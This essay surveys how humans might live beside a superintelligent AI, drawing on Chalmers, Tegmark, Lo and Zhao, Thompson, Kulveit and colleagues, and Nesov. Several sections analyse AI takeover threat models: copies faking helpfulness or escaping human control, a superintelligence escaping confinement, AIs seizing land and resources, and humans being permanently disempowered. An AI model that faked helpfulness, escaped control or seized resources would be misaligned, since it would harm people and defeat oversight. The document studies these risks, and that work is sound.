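# Living beside a far more intelligent AI: gradual gifts, being left behind, and whether humans would stay inferior

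## What coexistence with a superior intelligence could look like

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. None exists yet. People who write about superintelligence have mostly asked how soon it might arrive and whether humanity would survive it. If humanity does survive, people would share a world, perhaps for a very long time, with something that could out-think them at nearly everything. It is far from obvious who would make the decisions in that world or how well people would live. Coexistence here means any lasting state in which humans and a superintelligence both exist, whatever their relations.

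In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in nearly every area, from original scientific work to wisdom and dealing with others. This is the usual definition, and it applies regardless of what the intellect runs on or whether it has experiences. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify, although they do things that no individual can. Bostrom argued that they are not intellects and that they are bad at much that a single brain does easily, such as holding a conversation in real time.

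Later writers moved the bar. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wanted a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, most of them at Google DeepMind, measure the system against organisations. Theirs must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. (The experts get only the technology of 2010. With unlimited technology they could build a superintelligence and let it do the work.)

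For coexistence, it matters how high the bar for superintelligence is set. A well-organised humanity might still match a system that outperformed every individual person, but probably not one that outperformed entire research fields. Even the more capable system would be far from omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation limit any mind. Genewein and colleagues warn against assuming that a superintelligence could cure ageing, copy human brains into computers or restore the climate.

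### Speed, copies and quality

One mind can be ahead of another in more than one way. Katja Grace illustrates this with baking in *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a reading guide to one chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

Speed is the easiest gap to picture. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes a passage from Bostrom's book about a computer simulation of a human brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. That is about right, since four hours at that speed would give it about four and a half years of thinking. Such a mind need not be cleverer than the person it came from, so Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. Living beside it would still be strange, because a question that takes five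 seconds to ask would last nearly fourteen hours on its clock. Existing hardware leaves plenty of room for such a gap, as *Superintelligence 5* puts electronic components at ten million times the speed of neurons.

Copying a program can include its memory as well as its code, as Genewein and colleagues point out, so a copy of an AI surgeon would start work with everything the original had learned. A hospital that wants a second human surgeon as good as its first must wait years while somebody trains. With an AI surgeon, it could run a thousand copies during an epidemic and halt them afterwards without losing anything.

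The number of AI instances could become very large. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: 1.5 times more computing power per dollar, 2.5 times more spending on hardware, and a threefold gain from better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Tenfold growth each year for ten years would allow ten billion instances for every one that can run today, which is more than the number of living humans. They do not promise that these trends will last, and bigger models would use up part of the gain. More copies also help only when the work can be divided. In Grace's example, ten people looking for one fact on the internet find it only a little sooner than one person does, while one person running at ten times the speed finds it ten times sooner.

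Quality of thought is harder to illustrate, because nobody can write down a thought that no human could have. Bostrom therefore compares humans with other animals. A mouse at a calculus lecture would hear every word, but it would not understand the material even if the lecture were slowed down or more mice attended. Similarly, a superintelligence with a higher quality of thought could carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, even if it were no faster than a human at the tasks they share. Whether any subject is as far beyond people as calculus is beyond a mouse remains an open question. If one is, extra time would not help people understand it, whereas it would help them follow the work of a mind that was only faster.

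An AI that surpassed humans in one way would probably soon surpass them in others. A mind that was only faster than ours could use the extra centuries of thinking time to design a better mind, and a large enough group of copies could do the same. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's view that each form of superintelligence can lead to the others, so all of them could eventually do the same tasks.

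### Intelligence without a ladder

All this assumes that one mind can be more intelligent than another, which the technology writer Kevin Kelly denied in 2017. He argued that intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of cognition, not a single ladder with animals near the bottom, humans in the middle and future machines at the top. No one has a measure that could rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla, and a squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do. On this view, the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Kelly also argued from engineering that every design makes trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do most things worse than specialised minds do. Different machines already beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

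In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, two equally plausible scoring schemes might disagree about whether a system is more intelligent than humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others. They think this is more likely than a system that outperforms humans at virtually every intellectual task.

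*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, responds to Kelly with an example from baseball. Playing center field takes many abilities, including running, throwing, hitting for accuracy and hitting for power. Every major-league center fielder is still far better at it than the post's author, because each of them is better at every component. Similarly, if one mind scores higher than another on every ability, it ranks higher overall however the abilities are weighted, as long as every weight is positive. Having many dimensions of ability therefore makes some pairs of minds impossible to rank, but not all.

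This refutes the claim that the phrase is meaningless. It is a weaker argument against the prediction that no machine will ever lead in every respect. A commenter on the post also objected that nobody can list the component skills of intelligence the way everyone can list those of a center fielder.

A better reply drops the requirement that the AI surpass people in every ability. Chalmers restates his argument for superintelligence without using the word "intelligence". He starts with a capacity that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming. If a system programs better than people do, it can build another that programs better still. If a large enough increase in programming ability also brings some increase in another ability, such as a kind of scientific reasoning, then the second will rise sharply along with the first. This argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence.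 The capacities Chalmers has in mind include doing science, making weapons, taking over the world and bringing about world peace. Each link between capacities needs its own evidence, and he finds the link to science more plausible than the link to happiness.

For the purposes of coexistence, an AI would be superior if it had a wide lead in the abilities that decide who shapes the world. Squirrels are better than humans at remembering where acorns are, but humans decide whether the wood is cut down. If people kept a few strengths of their own, that would affect what they could offer a superintelligence, but it would not make them its equals.

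Kelly makes a different, stronger argument against what he calls "thinkism", the idea that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. Cells take time to grow and age, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A superintelligence could choose its experiments far better than people do, and might need far fewer of them, but it would still have to wait for some results. Even if it were perfectly generous, it could not provide every cure immediately.

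As of December 2026, AI has the uneven abilities that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, and it is very capable in some areas. Genewein and colleagues list, among the year's results, a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. AI still has trouble with everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity, two weaknesses that Chilson and Schwitzgebel name, and no system yet outperforms humans at nearly everything.

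### Four options and twelve scenarios

Chalmers sees four options for humans in a world with minds greater than theirs: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, humans survive but have little or no contact with the superior systems, perhaps with one or both groups living in a virtual world of their own. In inferiority, humans and machines share a world and interact, but humans are not the machines' peers. In integration, humans become superintelligent themselves, either by enhancing their brains or by uploading, which means moving a mind from its brain to a computer, and then enhancing the uploaded mind.

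Chalmers prefers integration. He sees isolation as a kind of cultural and technological isolationism, blind to progress elsewhere. He thinks inferiority may be unworkable because the machines would run so much faster than people, and that it also threatens the significance of human lives. The objection about speed is the weaker of the two. If a fast system had a reason to deal with people, it could slow down or set aside a slow part of itself to do so, much as a computer today waits between keystrokes.

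Humans living as inferiors to an AI could be anything from cherished dependants to caged animals. The physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* describes twelve possible aftermaths of advanced AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that Tegmark co-founded. The table shows where the eight most relevant to life with a superintelligence fall in the range from dependant to caged animal.

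| Scenario | What happens | Nearest option |
|---|---|---|
| Protector god | The AI raises human happiness by hidden interventions that leave people feeling in control; many doubt it exists | Inferiority, mostly unnoticed |
| Benevolent dictator | The AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve | Inferiority |
| Zookeeper | The AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament it | Inferiority |
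| Gatekeeper | The AI interferes only as much as it must to prevent another superintelligence; technology stays capped for good | Between isolation and inferiority |
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live in peace under property rights | Inferiority for ordinary humans, integration for any who become superintelligent |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine the AI and use the wealth and technology it produces, for good or ill | Inferiority in intellect, though humans hold the power |
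| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who see them as worthy heirs | Extinction, with a graceful exit |
| Conquerors | The AI gets rid of humans | Extinction |

In three of the remaining four scenarios, superintelligence never arrives because a surveillance state bans the research, society returns to pre-technological life, or humanity destroys itself first. The fourth is an egalitarian utopia without property where humans, cyborgs and uploads live together. Conn's summary mentions no superintelligence in it.

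Some of Tegmark's scenarios fit awkwardly into Chalmers's categories, especially the enslaved god. Chalmers sorts futures by how minds compare and how much they interact, while Tegmark's also differ in who holds power. A confined superintelligence would be more intelligent than humans but under their control. That arrangement looks hard to maintain, since Chalmers thinks a superintelligence that wanted to escape a virtual world almost certainly would. In most lasting forms of coexistence, the more intelligent side would therefore probably also hold power. The gatekeeper is awkward to place because most people might never deal with it, yet it would permanently set the limits of their technology.

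Humanity ends in the descendants scenario, though this may be the kindest way for it to end. From here on, this report assumes that humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence. How likely that is remains a large, separate question.

### Gradual release and departure

Each of these options and scenarios describes one point in time. Over a long coexistence, people would move between them, and the direction would depend largely on how the superintelligence used its lead.

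In gradual release, the AI hands over knowledge and technology in stages, although it could give more at once. It might supply vaccines in one decade and cheap energy in the next, and hold back the means of redesigning human minds until much later. People start out in inferiority but need not stay there, since the later gifts could include the enhancements that integration requires. Chalmers mentions that the AI systems' designers may have made them value human enhancement.

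Departure means that the superintelligence turns to its own projects and has little to do with humans, who drift towards isolation whether they want it or not. None of the twelve scenarios, as Conn summarises them, has the AI simply leave. Genewein and colleagues come closer with co-author Marcus Hutter's idea of digital intelligences that live in a virtual world of pure computation and keep improving it. As that world speeds up, they see the physical one slow down enormously. But they still want more computing hardware, which takes energy and space that humans also use, so an AI could lose all interest in people and still compete with them.

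A superintelligent AI would need some reason to release gifts to humans gradually, whether concern for people or a benefit from dealing with them. It could depart out of indifference, but humans would survive its departure only if it left them enough to live on. It might also do both, giving for a century before it departs.

### Welfare, autonomy and status

Whether either path would be good for people depends on whether the measure is welfare, autonomy or relative status. Welfare is how well people's lives go for them, in areas such as health, safety and happiness. Autonomy is how much control people have over their own lives and their common affairs. Relative status is where humans rank among the minds around them.

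Suppose a superintelligence finds a cure for cancer and puts it in the world's drinking water without asking anyone. Welfare rises sharply, but autonomy falls because eight billion people have been treated without their consent. Humans' relative status doesn't change, since they are still less intelligent than the AI. Now suppose the superintelligence publishes the recipe and lets each country decide whether to use it. This preserves much more autonomy, but some patients die while governments deliberate, and humans' relative status is still the same. In a third version, the superintelligence keeps the cure to itself and human researchers find it thirty years later. They can be proud of their discovery, but a great many people have died in the meantime who could have been cured.

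Releasing an AI's gifts gradually is clearly attractive for human welfare but also clearly a danger to autonomy, because whoever sets the timetable also controls much else. If the AI left, roughly the reverse would be true, since people would run their own affairs but would have to cure any remaining diseases themselves. Humans would not become the most intelligent again merely by waiting in either case, though after a departure they might go for years without being reminded that a superior intelligence exists.

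## Coexistence that rests on mutual need or trade

In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day be to humans what humans are to horses and dogs. He thought people might be better off as a result. He reasoned that farmers look after their animals because they need them, and that machines would need people to fuel them, repair them and build their successors. If Great Britain lost all its animals except the humans and could not trade abroad, a great many people would die, and Butler expected machines to fare at least as badly without humans. He therefore thought it reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly".

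Butler knew that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce without human help. He thought people would work hard to bring that about because they were eager to see "a fertile union between two steam engines", and he closed the letter by calling for war to the death against every machine. He did not mention another weakness, which is that needing others does not require treating them kindly. A farmer needs hens but can keep them in cramped cages, because they still lay eggs there. Need would give an AI a reason to treat people well only if it got more out of them that way than by treating them badly.

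### Helpfulness as insurance

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) turns Butler's conjecture into a mathematical model of AI copies that multiply and compete for computing power. Copies that share a trained model and infrastructure form a lineage. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either does something useful for humans, which slows its own multiplication, or puts all its resources into multiplying. Each lineage has a fixed tendency to help, and the lineages that grow fastest come to dominate. The model doesn't require any copy to care about people or decide to cooperate.

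An AI lineage gains no advantage over its rivals by helping humanity in general. Suppose one lineage helps to wipe out malaria. Healthier people build more data centres, but rival lineages run in those data centres too. Only the helpful lineage spent resources on the work, and its rivals share the benefit, so it falls behind them.

This changes when all the copies of an AI lineage can fail together. In September 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematics problem. A fault in something that all the copies of a lineage rely on could stop them all at once, and someone would then have to restore them. If humans mainly restore the copies that have been helpful, helpfulness works like insurance, because the lineage gives up something to help humans in normal periods and is restored after a disaster.

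The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Lo and Zhao. In a normal period, each self-directed copy becomes three and each helpful copy becomes two. On average, a failure stops everything in one period out of ten. Humans then restore all the helpful copies but none of the others. The table follows three lineages through nine normal periods and one failure.

| Share of copies that help | Copies after nine normal periods, per starting copy | Copies after the failure |
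|---|---|---|
| None | 19,683 | 0 |
| 30% | 7,626 | 2,288 |
| All | 512 | 512 |

A lineage that never helps people grows fastest until the first failure wipes it out, while one that always helps survives but grows slowly. If a share f of a lineage's copies help, the lineage multiplies by 3 − f in a normal period and by f in a failure. Because growth compounds, the long-run rate depends on the average logarithm of those factors, 0.9 ln(3 − f) + 0.1 ln f. This is largest when 0.1/f equals 0.9/(3 − f), which gives f = 0.3. A lineage with that share grows about 2.17-fold per period, compared with 1.87-fold for one that always helps. It eventually outnumbers all others, even though seven in ten of its copies do nothing for people.

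### How the insurance lapses

If every copy, helpful or not, can also restore a fraction r of itself after a failure without human help, the lineage multiplies by f + r in a failure, and the best helpful share falls to 0.3 − 0.9r. That share reaches zero at r = 1/3, even though human help is still three times as powerful as the lineage's own repair.

Poor aim by humans does similar damage. When people can't tell the two kinds of copy apart, they restore some copies that never helped and abandon some that did. Lo and Zhao's general formula for the best share, when humans offer nothing except restoration, is

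f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)r/(2s − 1)

where p is the chance of a failure, c is the fraction of a copy's resources that helping costs, and s is the chance that a helpful copy gets restored. A self-directed copy gets restored with chance 1 − s, and any result below zero counts as zero. The illustration has p = 0.1, c = 1/3 and s = 1. If s drops to 0.9, the best share falls from 0.3 to about 0.19 even when r is zero. At 0.8 it is nothing. Humans would have to judge correctly more than four times in five, and a superintelligence would presumably be very good at looking helpful.

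The model is more favorable to humans than it may appear, because it assumes that each copy acts independently. A superintelligence might well coordinate all its copies. Lo and Zhao show that such a lineage can no longer hedge, so it either always helps or never helps. With the illustrative numbers, a coordinated lineage would stop helping once it could restore about 2.7% of its copies unaided, while an uncoordinated one would not stop until 33%.

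Competition also pushes lineages towards these thresholds. A lineage can put resources into its own repair equipment, and once that equipment restores more copies than helpfulness does for the same resources, the fastest-growing lineages stop being helpful completely. Even if that equipment doesn't improve, a growing AI population has to share a limited number of human repairers, so each copy can expect less from them. Judging AI behaviour also takes effort, and people who skip it still benefit if others do it, so the careful judges may die out or give up. Lo and Zhao find that judging can sustain itself if those who do it keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only once enough people take part.

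Some helpfulness may survive all this but still be too little. Suppose that each self-directed copy harms people as much as each helpful copy benefits them, and that AI's influence keeps growing as copies multiply. Humans then need at least half of all copies to be helpful. In the illustration with r = 0.2, the lineage does best when the helpful share is only 0.12. The lineage could also grow about 2.3-fold per period without human help, so humanity's decline would not slow it down. In the model, people eventually die out even though the AI population still helps them a little.

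The result is different if AI cannot repair itself at all and fewer humans means less repair. AI then cannot drive human numbers to zero, because each failure cuts the AI population and people recover. Between these cases, the outcome depends partly on luck. In 52% of 1,000 simulated histories that began from the same position, helpfulness rose high enough within ten human generations to secure human growth. Early failures helped people by giving the human population time to grow before AI became abundant.

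Humans could also punish unhelpful systems while they still control which ones run. In Lo and Zhao's example, helping uses a tenth of a copy's resources, faking help uses 15%, and escaping human control uses 20%, while inspectors misjudge one copy in ten. Honest help does best only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an offender's offspring. A milder penalty doesn't deter offenders, and under a harsher one faking works better, because honest copies are sometimes punished by mistake. If control later ends and people stop distinguishing helpful systems from the rest, the gains can disappear quickly. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, the ratio of fully helpful copies to self-directed ones falls to about 8% of its former value within one human generation.

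Lo and Zhao tested these conditions together by drawing 400,000 random combinations of the main quantities, with AI entirely dependent on human repair. In 2.4% of them, AI was helpful enough for humans to survive. Much more favourable ranges raised the figure to 99.7%. The ranges were chosen for illustration, so neither figure is a real-world probability. The result improves greatly if people also reward helpful copies in normal times. A bonus worth a fifth of a copy's usual earnings raises the 2.4% to 36.4%. When the bonus fully covers the cost of helping, the best share of helpful copies is 100%, and AI stays helpful even without a disaster.

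### What humans could sell

Paying an AI for help in normal times is trade, which requires humans to have something the AI wants. Standard economic theory suggests that humans could have something to offer even a superintelligence that does every job better. This is the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 100 contracts or clean 10 rooms, while a person can draft one contract or clean one room. The machine is better at both, but it could draft ten contracts in the time it takes to clean a room, while the person could draft only one. If the machine gives the person five contracts in exchange for cleaning a room, it ends up with five more contracts than if it had cleaned the room itself, and the person ends up with four more than if they had spent the hour drafting. Econlib's *AI and comparative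 advantage* uses the same reasoning to argue that the most delicate part of a patient's case is better left to a human radiologist, because the computing power it would take could instead diagnose thousands of other scans.

The argument holds as long as machine time is scarce, but it shows only that people will have work, not that the work will pay well. In the example, nobody would pay a person more than a tenth of the price of a machine hour to clean a room. If a machine hour costs $50, the person can earn at most $5 an hour. If it costs $1, the limit is ten cents. The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches the same conclusion for the whole economy using a growth model. As *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) summarises it, wages settle at the cost of the computing power that would do the same work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero as computing power expands.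 One reason for hope, according to the note, is that seeing, moving and handling objects may take so much computation that people keep doing physical work for a long time, or permanently if computing power stops growing.

The forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* takes the optimistic view that people will specialise and trade with AIs because the two are far from perfect substitutes, though it concedes that this is not a mathematical deduction. There are far fewer horses now than before cars and tractors, even though horses are still useful and people keep some for pleasure. *On comparative advantage and AGI* draws the lesson that no economic law guarantees enough jobs for humans, or pay above any particular level.

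In the worst case for people, the land that feeds them would be more productive if it powered machines. Suppose a person cleans ten rooms a day and lives on the food from one plot of land, which could be covered with solar panels instead. If the panels could run a machine for half an hour a day, the machine would clean five rooms, so the land is more productive when it feeds the person. If they could run it for ten hours, it would clean a hundred. The person would still have a comparative advantage in cleaning, but whoever controlled the plot would do better by evicting them.

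Comparative advantage describes how two parties should divide work, but it assumes that both will be fed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, makes this point in a passage quoted in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*. He writes that nothing in Ricardo's theory implies that the Earth could produce more with $77 worth of sunlight than a superintelligence could. Native Americans' labour was likewise not necessarily worth more to European settlers than their land. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* expects trade with humans to have further drawbacks, because they would waste valuable materials that a machine would use well and because dealing with them at all would take effort.

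A superintelligence also might not need to pay. A follow-up to the post on horses, written a year later, points out that nobody has to trade with people they can rob or force to work. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* imagines an AI that could either buy a person's output, a hundred cat videos a day, or try to seize the person's resources, and estimates that the AI would try to seize them even if its chance of success were only one in fifty thousand. People therefore need some other protection against theft before trade can make their lives better.

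### A predator with reasons to hold back

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) makes a more careful case for restraint, which assumes that the AI is willing to steal. The AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips. It buys the zinc if a government can punish theft and punishing costs the government less than the theft would. Thompson then removes humanity's defences from the scenario one at a time.

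First he makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes everything, the miners move to a rival's territory and it loses their future output. A patient AI therefore takes only a little so that they stay. This result requires miners who can move, AIs that don't collude, and a rival that would take less from the miners than the local AI does when it steals, perhaps because the rival wants less zinc.

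Thompson next considers an AI without rivals, borrowing from the economist Mancur Olson, who explained why a settled tyrant taxes his subjects while a passing bandit takes everything they have. Suppose the AI can seize 100 tons of zinc this year, after which its discouraged subjects produce only 20 tons a year for it to seize. Alternatively, it can tax them 60 tons every year. Taxing yields 40 tons less this year but 40 tons more every year after, so the AI prefers to tax if it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition easily, since a digital mind has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. He warns against the proposal to make AIs safer by having them care only about the short term, because a short-sighted AI would seize everything it could.

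Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that gets only one chance to take from humans. Even then, humans can threaten to produce no more than they need to survive. The AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it pays in advance. Thompson adapted this idea from Peter Leeson's research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. For the threat to work, the AI must be willing to wait for delivery, and it must prefer ignoring poor humans to robbing them. Humans must also all keep to the refusal, since a miner who produces a surplus invites theft, and the AI must be unable to force anyone to work.

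Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome requires three things at once: humans who cannot punish, humans who cannot leave, and an AI that is short-sighted. This seems to overlook the possibility that the AI could use the mine better than the miners can. In his model, the AI's income falls after it steals everything because nobody else produces zinc. Suppose instead that it drives the miners out, spends two years building robots, and then extracts 150 tons a year forever. An AI that values next year's zinc more than about 63% as highly as this year's would prefer that to collecting 60 tons a year in tax. Patience, which protects the miners in Thompson's model, would then give the AI a reason to drive them out. Thompson argues in a footnote that the AI's time would be too valuable to spend on mining. This is the comparative advantage argument again, and it still fails when the resources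 that support a person would produce more in a machine.

Even where Thompson's argument succeeds, it gives little reason to expect more than survival. In discussing slavery, he expects a patient owner to provide food, healthcare and education wherever these raise output. Enslaved people might be healthy and reasonably safe, but they would have almost no autonomy.

### Institutions that stop needing people

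Human societies already restrain the powerful through their need for other people, and that need could disappear without any single AI deciding to take over. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they cannot run without human participation. Wages have made up around 60% of American national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

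Oil states show some of what can happen when a government needs its people less. Where most revenue comes from oil, rulers can pay off the elite and the army, and they depend less on everyone else's consent. If AI did most of the work, every government could resemble an oil state, with taxes on AI profits in place of oil revenue. Governments could also have AI police and soldiers that never disobey. Elections and courts might continue, but politicians would risk much less by ignoring them.

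The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and gives every citizen a generous income, people can buy what they need, but they now depend on the state for everything while the state depends on them for very little. Kulveit and colleagues think that companies would meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that any firm or country that insisted on keeping humans in charge would lose out to competitors that did not.

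Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich by present standards but control less and less of what happens. They compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which produce more and better art than ever but have little influence on the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If the milder outcome could never be reversed, it would be permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives, perhaps in comfort, but never again has more than a small share of resources and influence.

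The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in this story hardly resist. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but no reaction against these losses. Jedlička argues that historically, new technologies provoke movements and countermovements, and societies change course in ways that nobody predicted from earlier trends. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who describes technology as opening a door that people may still decline to walk through.

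This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast, but it is much less reassuring about a society where disempowerment has already happened. Strikes work because employers need labour, uprisings succeed when soldiers refuse to shoot, and Thompson's threat to stop mining zinc relies on the same kind of leverage. All of these would weaken together as AI took over the work, so people would have to resist successfully while they still had something to withhold.

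### Living off property

Another reply is that people don't have to be useful to live well. Retirees mostly produce nothing for sale, yet they live comfortably on savings and pensions, and the law protects them from stronger people who could otherwise rob them. Humans could enter the age of superintelligence owning land, companies and shares, and live off the returns. The forum post *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* calls such a future "peaceful human disempowerment", in which humanity loses most of its relative wealth and authority but keeps its rights, and nobody resorts to violence.

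Humans can grow richer even as their share of the world's wealth shrinks. If humans and AIs each began with half of that wealth, and human wealth grew by 2% a year while AI wealth grew by 10%, after fifty years humans would be 2.7 times as rich but own only about 2% of the total. They would be badly off only if the things they needed, such as farmland and energy, rose in price faster than their investments grew, which could happen if AIs wanted the same things.

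Someone would still have to enforce the law. Retirees are safe partly because they vote, and because police officers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas an AI will never become human. *The case for AI property rights* suggests that owning property could give AIs another reason to uphold the law. Each would have reason to fear being the next victim once robbery became normal, and everyone loses when the threat of robbery discourages work and investment. The law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that under present law humans and AIs each do best by permanently disabling the other side, whatever the other does. It proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that the two sides could build up a habit of small, profitable exchanges that neither would want to lose.

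Giving AIs these rights would probably help most in the early years, when humans still have goods and services that AIs want and a war would badly damage both sides. The idea is weaker against a superintelligence. AIs would fear being next only if they saw the robbery of humans as a precedent for robbing one another, and they might easily distinguish the two. European settlers took land from Native Americans while upholding property rights among themselves. AIs that wrote the tax code could even take land legally, by taxing it so heavily that no human owner could pay. As the human share of property shrinks, AIs would give up less by leaving it alone. But they would also lose very little by taking it, and people would then be relying mainly on the AIs' goodwill.

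## An AI that turns to its own projects

A superintelligence that no longer needed people might rob them or lose interest in them. If it lost interest, it could leave the Earth, stay and ignore everyone, or set aside a protected reserve for people and use everything else itself. People would fare very differently in each case.

### Leaving, ignoring or fencing off

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), AIs leave humans behind gently. People form friendships and love affairs with AI operating systems, which develop much faster than their users do. Eventually the AIs all leave for a place humans can't reach. Their users lose companions they loved, but they keep their homes, their jobs and one another. The departure does so little damage because the film lets the AIs think without matter, so they have no reason to take anything with them.

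In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, a podcast listener asks why an AI couldn't just blast off to somewhere more interesting and leave people alone. A real AI would run on hardware, though, and most of what it would want is here. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years of the Earth, and an AI could use that mass for computing. The Sun is eight light minutes away and the next star is 4.25 light years away, so even an AI heading for the stars would have good reason to use the Sun first. It could also send out copies of itself and still stay.

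In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981), the American military builds Golem as a strategist, but it loses interest in war and lectures to scientists about evolution and the limits of the human mind. Then it stops talking, and nobody is sure why. People remain independent and still have the texts of the lectures, but without Golem nobody can explain the difficult parts.

Lem's machine sits in its building and needs very little. An AI that ignored people while it covered continents with factories would be far more dangerous. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Nate Soares's 2023 essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, writes that very fast industrial growth could wreck the climate. He finds this a more plausible danger than the AI taking the Sun's light.

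John Clark Levin expects people to fight back rather than die passively as the AI's industry spreads, so he thinks that either relatively few people would die or everyone would. The AI may therefore ignore people only briefly, because once they began to sabotage the factories that were poisoning their farmland, it would have to move the factories, fight, or draw a boundary.

The AI might set aside a reserve for people, such as the whole Earth with its sunlight, a sealed habitat, or a simulated world inside a computer, and protect that place from the AI's own industry. People would keep their lives and whatever the reserve contained, but they would have no say over where its boundary lay or over anything beyond it. If that never changed, they would be permanently disempowered.

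### Why slight goodwill might be enough

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) that something like a reserve is the likely result if AI development stays on its present course. He starts from a superintelligence at technological maturity, when nearly every technology that physics allows already exists. It would have no use for people. Butler saw that as the danger, as did Lo and Zhao, but Nesov finds some comfort in it. People cage hens, and have mistreated those they conquered, because they gained from it. An AI that wanted nothing from people would gain nothing by making them miserable. But an AI might have other motives, such as wanting to experiment on humans out of curiosity.

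Nesov next assumes that keeping people alive would take very little of a superintelligence's resources. Humans today let species die out largely because saving them is expensive or awkward. Somebody has to notice the danger, governments have to cooperate, and farmers have to put up with wolves. A superintelligence could manage all of that easily. Nesov expects it to be short of matter and energy rather than skill. Once it had given people some matter, it could turn that matter into about as good a place to live as the amount allows.

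People live on the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is about 4.5 parts in ten billion of what the Sun gives off. The Earth has a radius r of about 6.4 million metres and catches light over a disc of area πr². At the Earth's distance d from the Sun, about 150 billion metres, the Sun's light is spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore r²/(4d²).

Sparing people might also slow the AI down. The universe is expanding, so galaxies keep passing permanently out of reach. Nesov estimates that a civilisation from Earth could still reach about four billion galaxies, with an expected loss of one for every few years of delay. If the loss is one every three years, an AI that waited a month for humanity's sake would lose about a thirty-sixth of a galaxy, or about seven trillionths of what it could reach.

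The argument still depends on AIs having some goodwill towards humans, and Nesov says plainly that it fails without it. He compares the goodwill needed to what humans would probably feel towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not want it to die out or suffer if saving it was completely safe and took almost no resources. AIs might pick up that much concern from training on human writing, or from attempts to align them that only partly worked. They would also have to keep their values, and those of their successors, from drifting for as long as humanity lasted.

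Nesov roughly estimates a 20% chance of extinction, a 2% chance that humanity gains a significant part of the reachable universe, and a 1% chance of a future seriously at odds with what people would want. He assigns nearly all the rest to permanent disempowerment. A reader of his essay objects that this outcome depends on a fragile balance, because an AI that valued humans a little less would let them die out and one that valued them a little more would share power with them. But the balance looks less fragile if sparing people would take a trillionth of the AI's resources and giving them a thousandth would count as sharing power. An AI willing to give any amount between the two would then keep humans alive but disempowered, and the upper limit of that range is a billion times the lower one.

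Nesov's broad definition of survival is a more serious problem. He uses "the future of humanity" to mean everything that develops out of present civilisation, which need not include biological humans. He concedes that a very stingy AI could let everyone die and rebuild humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. He also expects the AI to make humanity harmless, perhaps by denying it direct access to the physical world. His conclusion would therefore hold even if the AI killed everyone and reconstructed them in a pleasant simulated society, an outcome that the people killed would surely have opposed.

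### The $77 that nobody sends you

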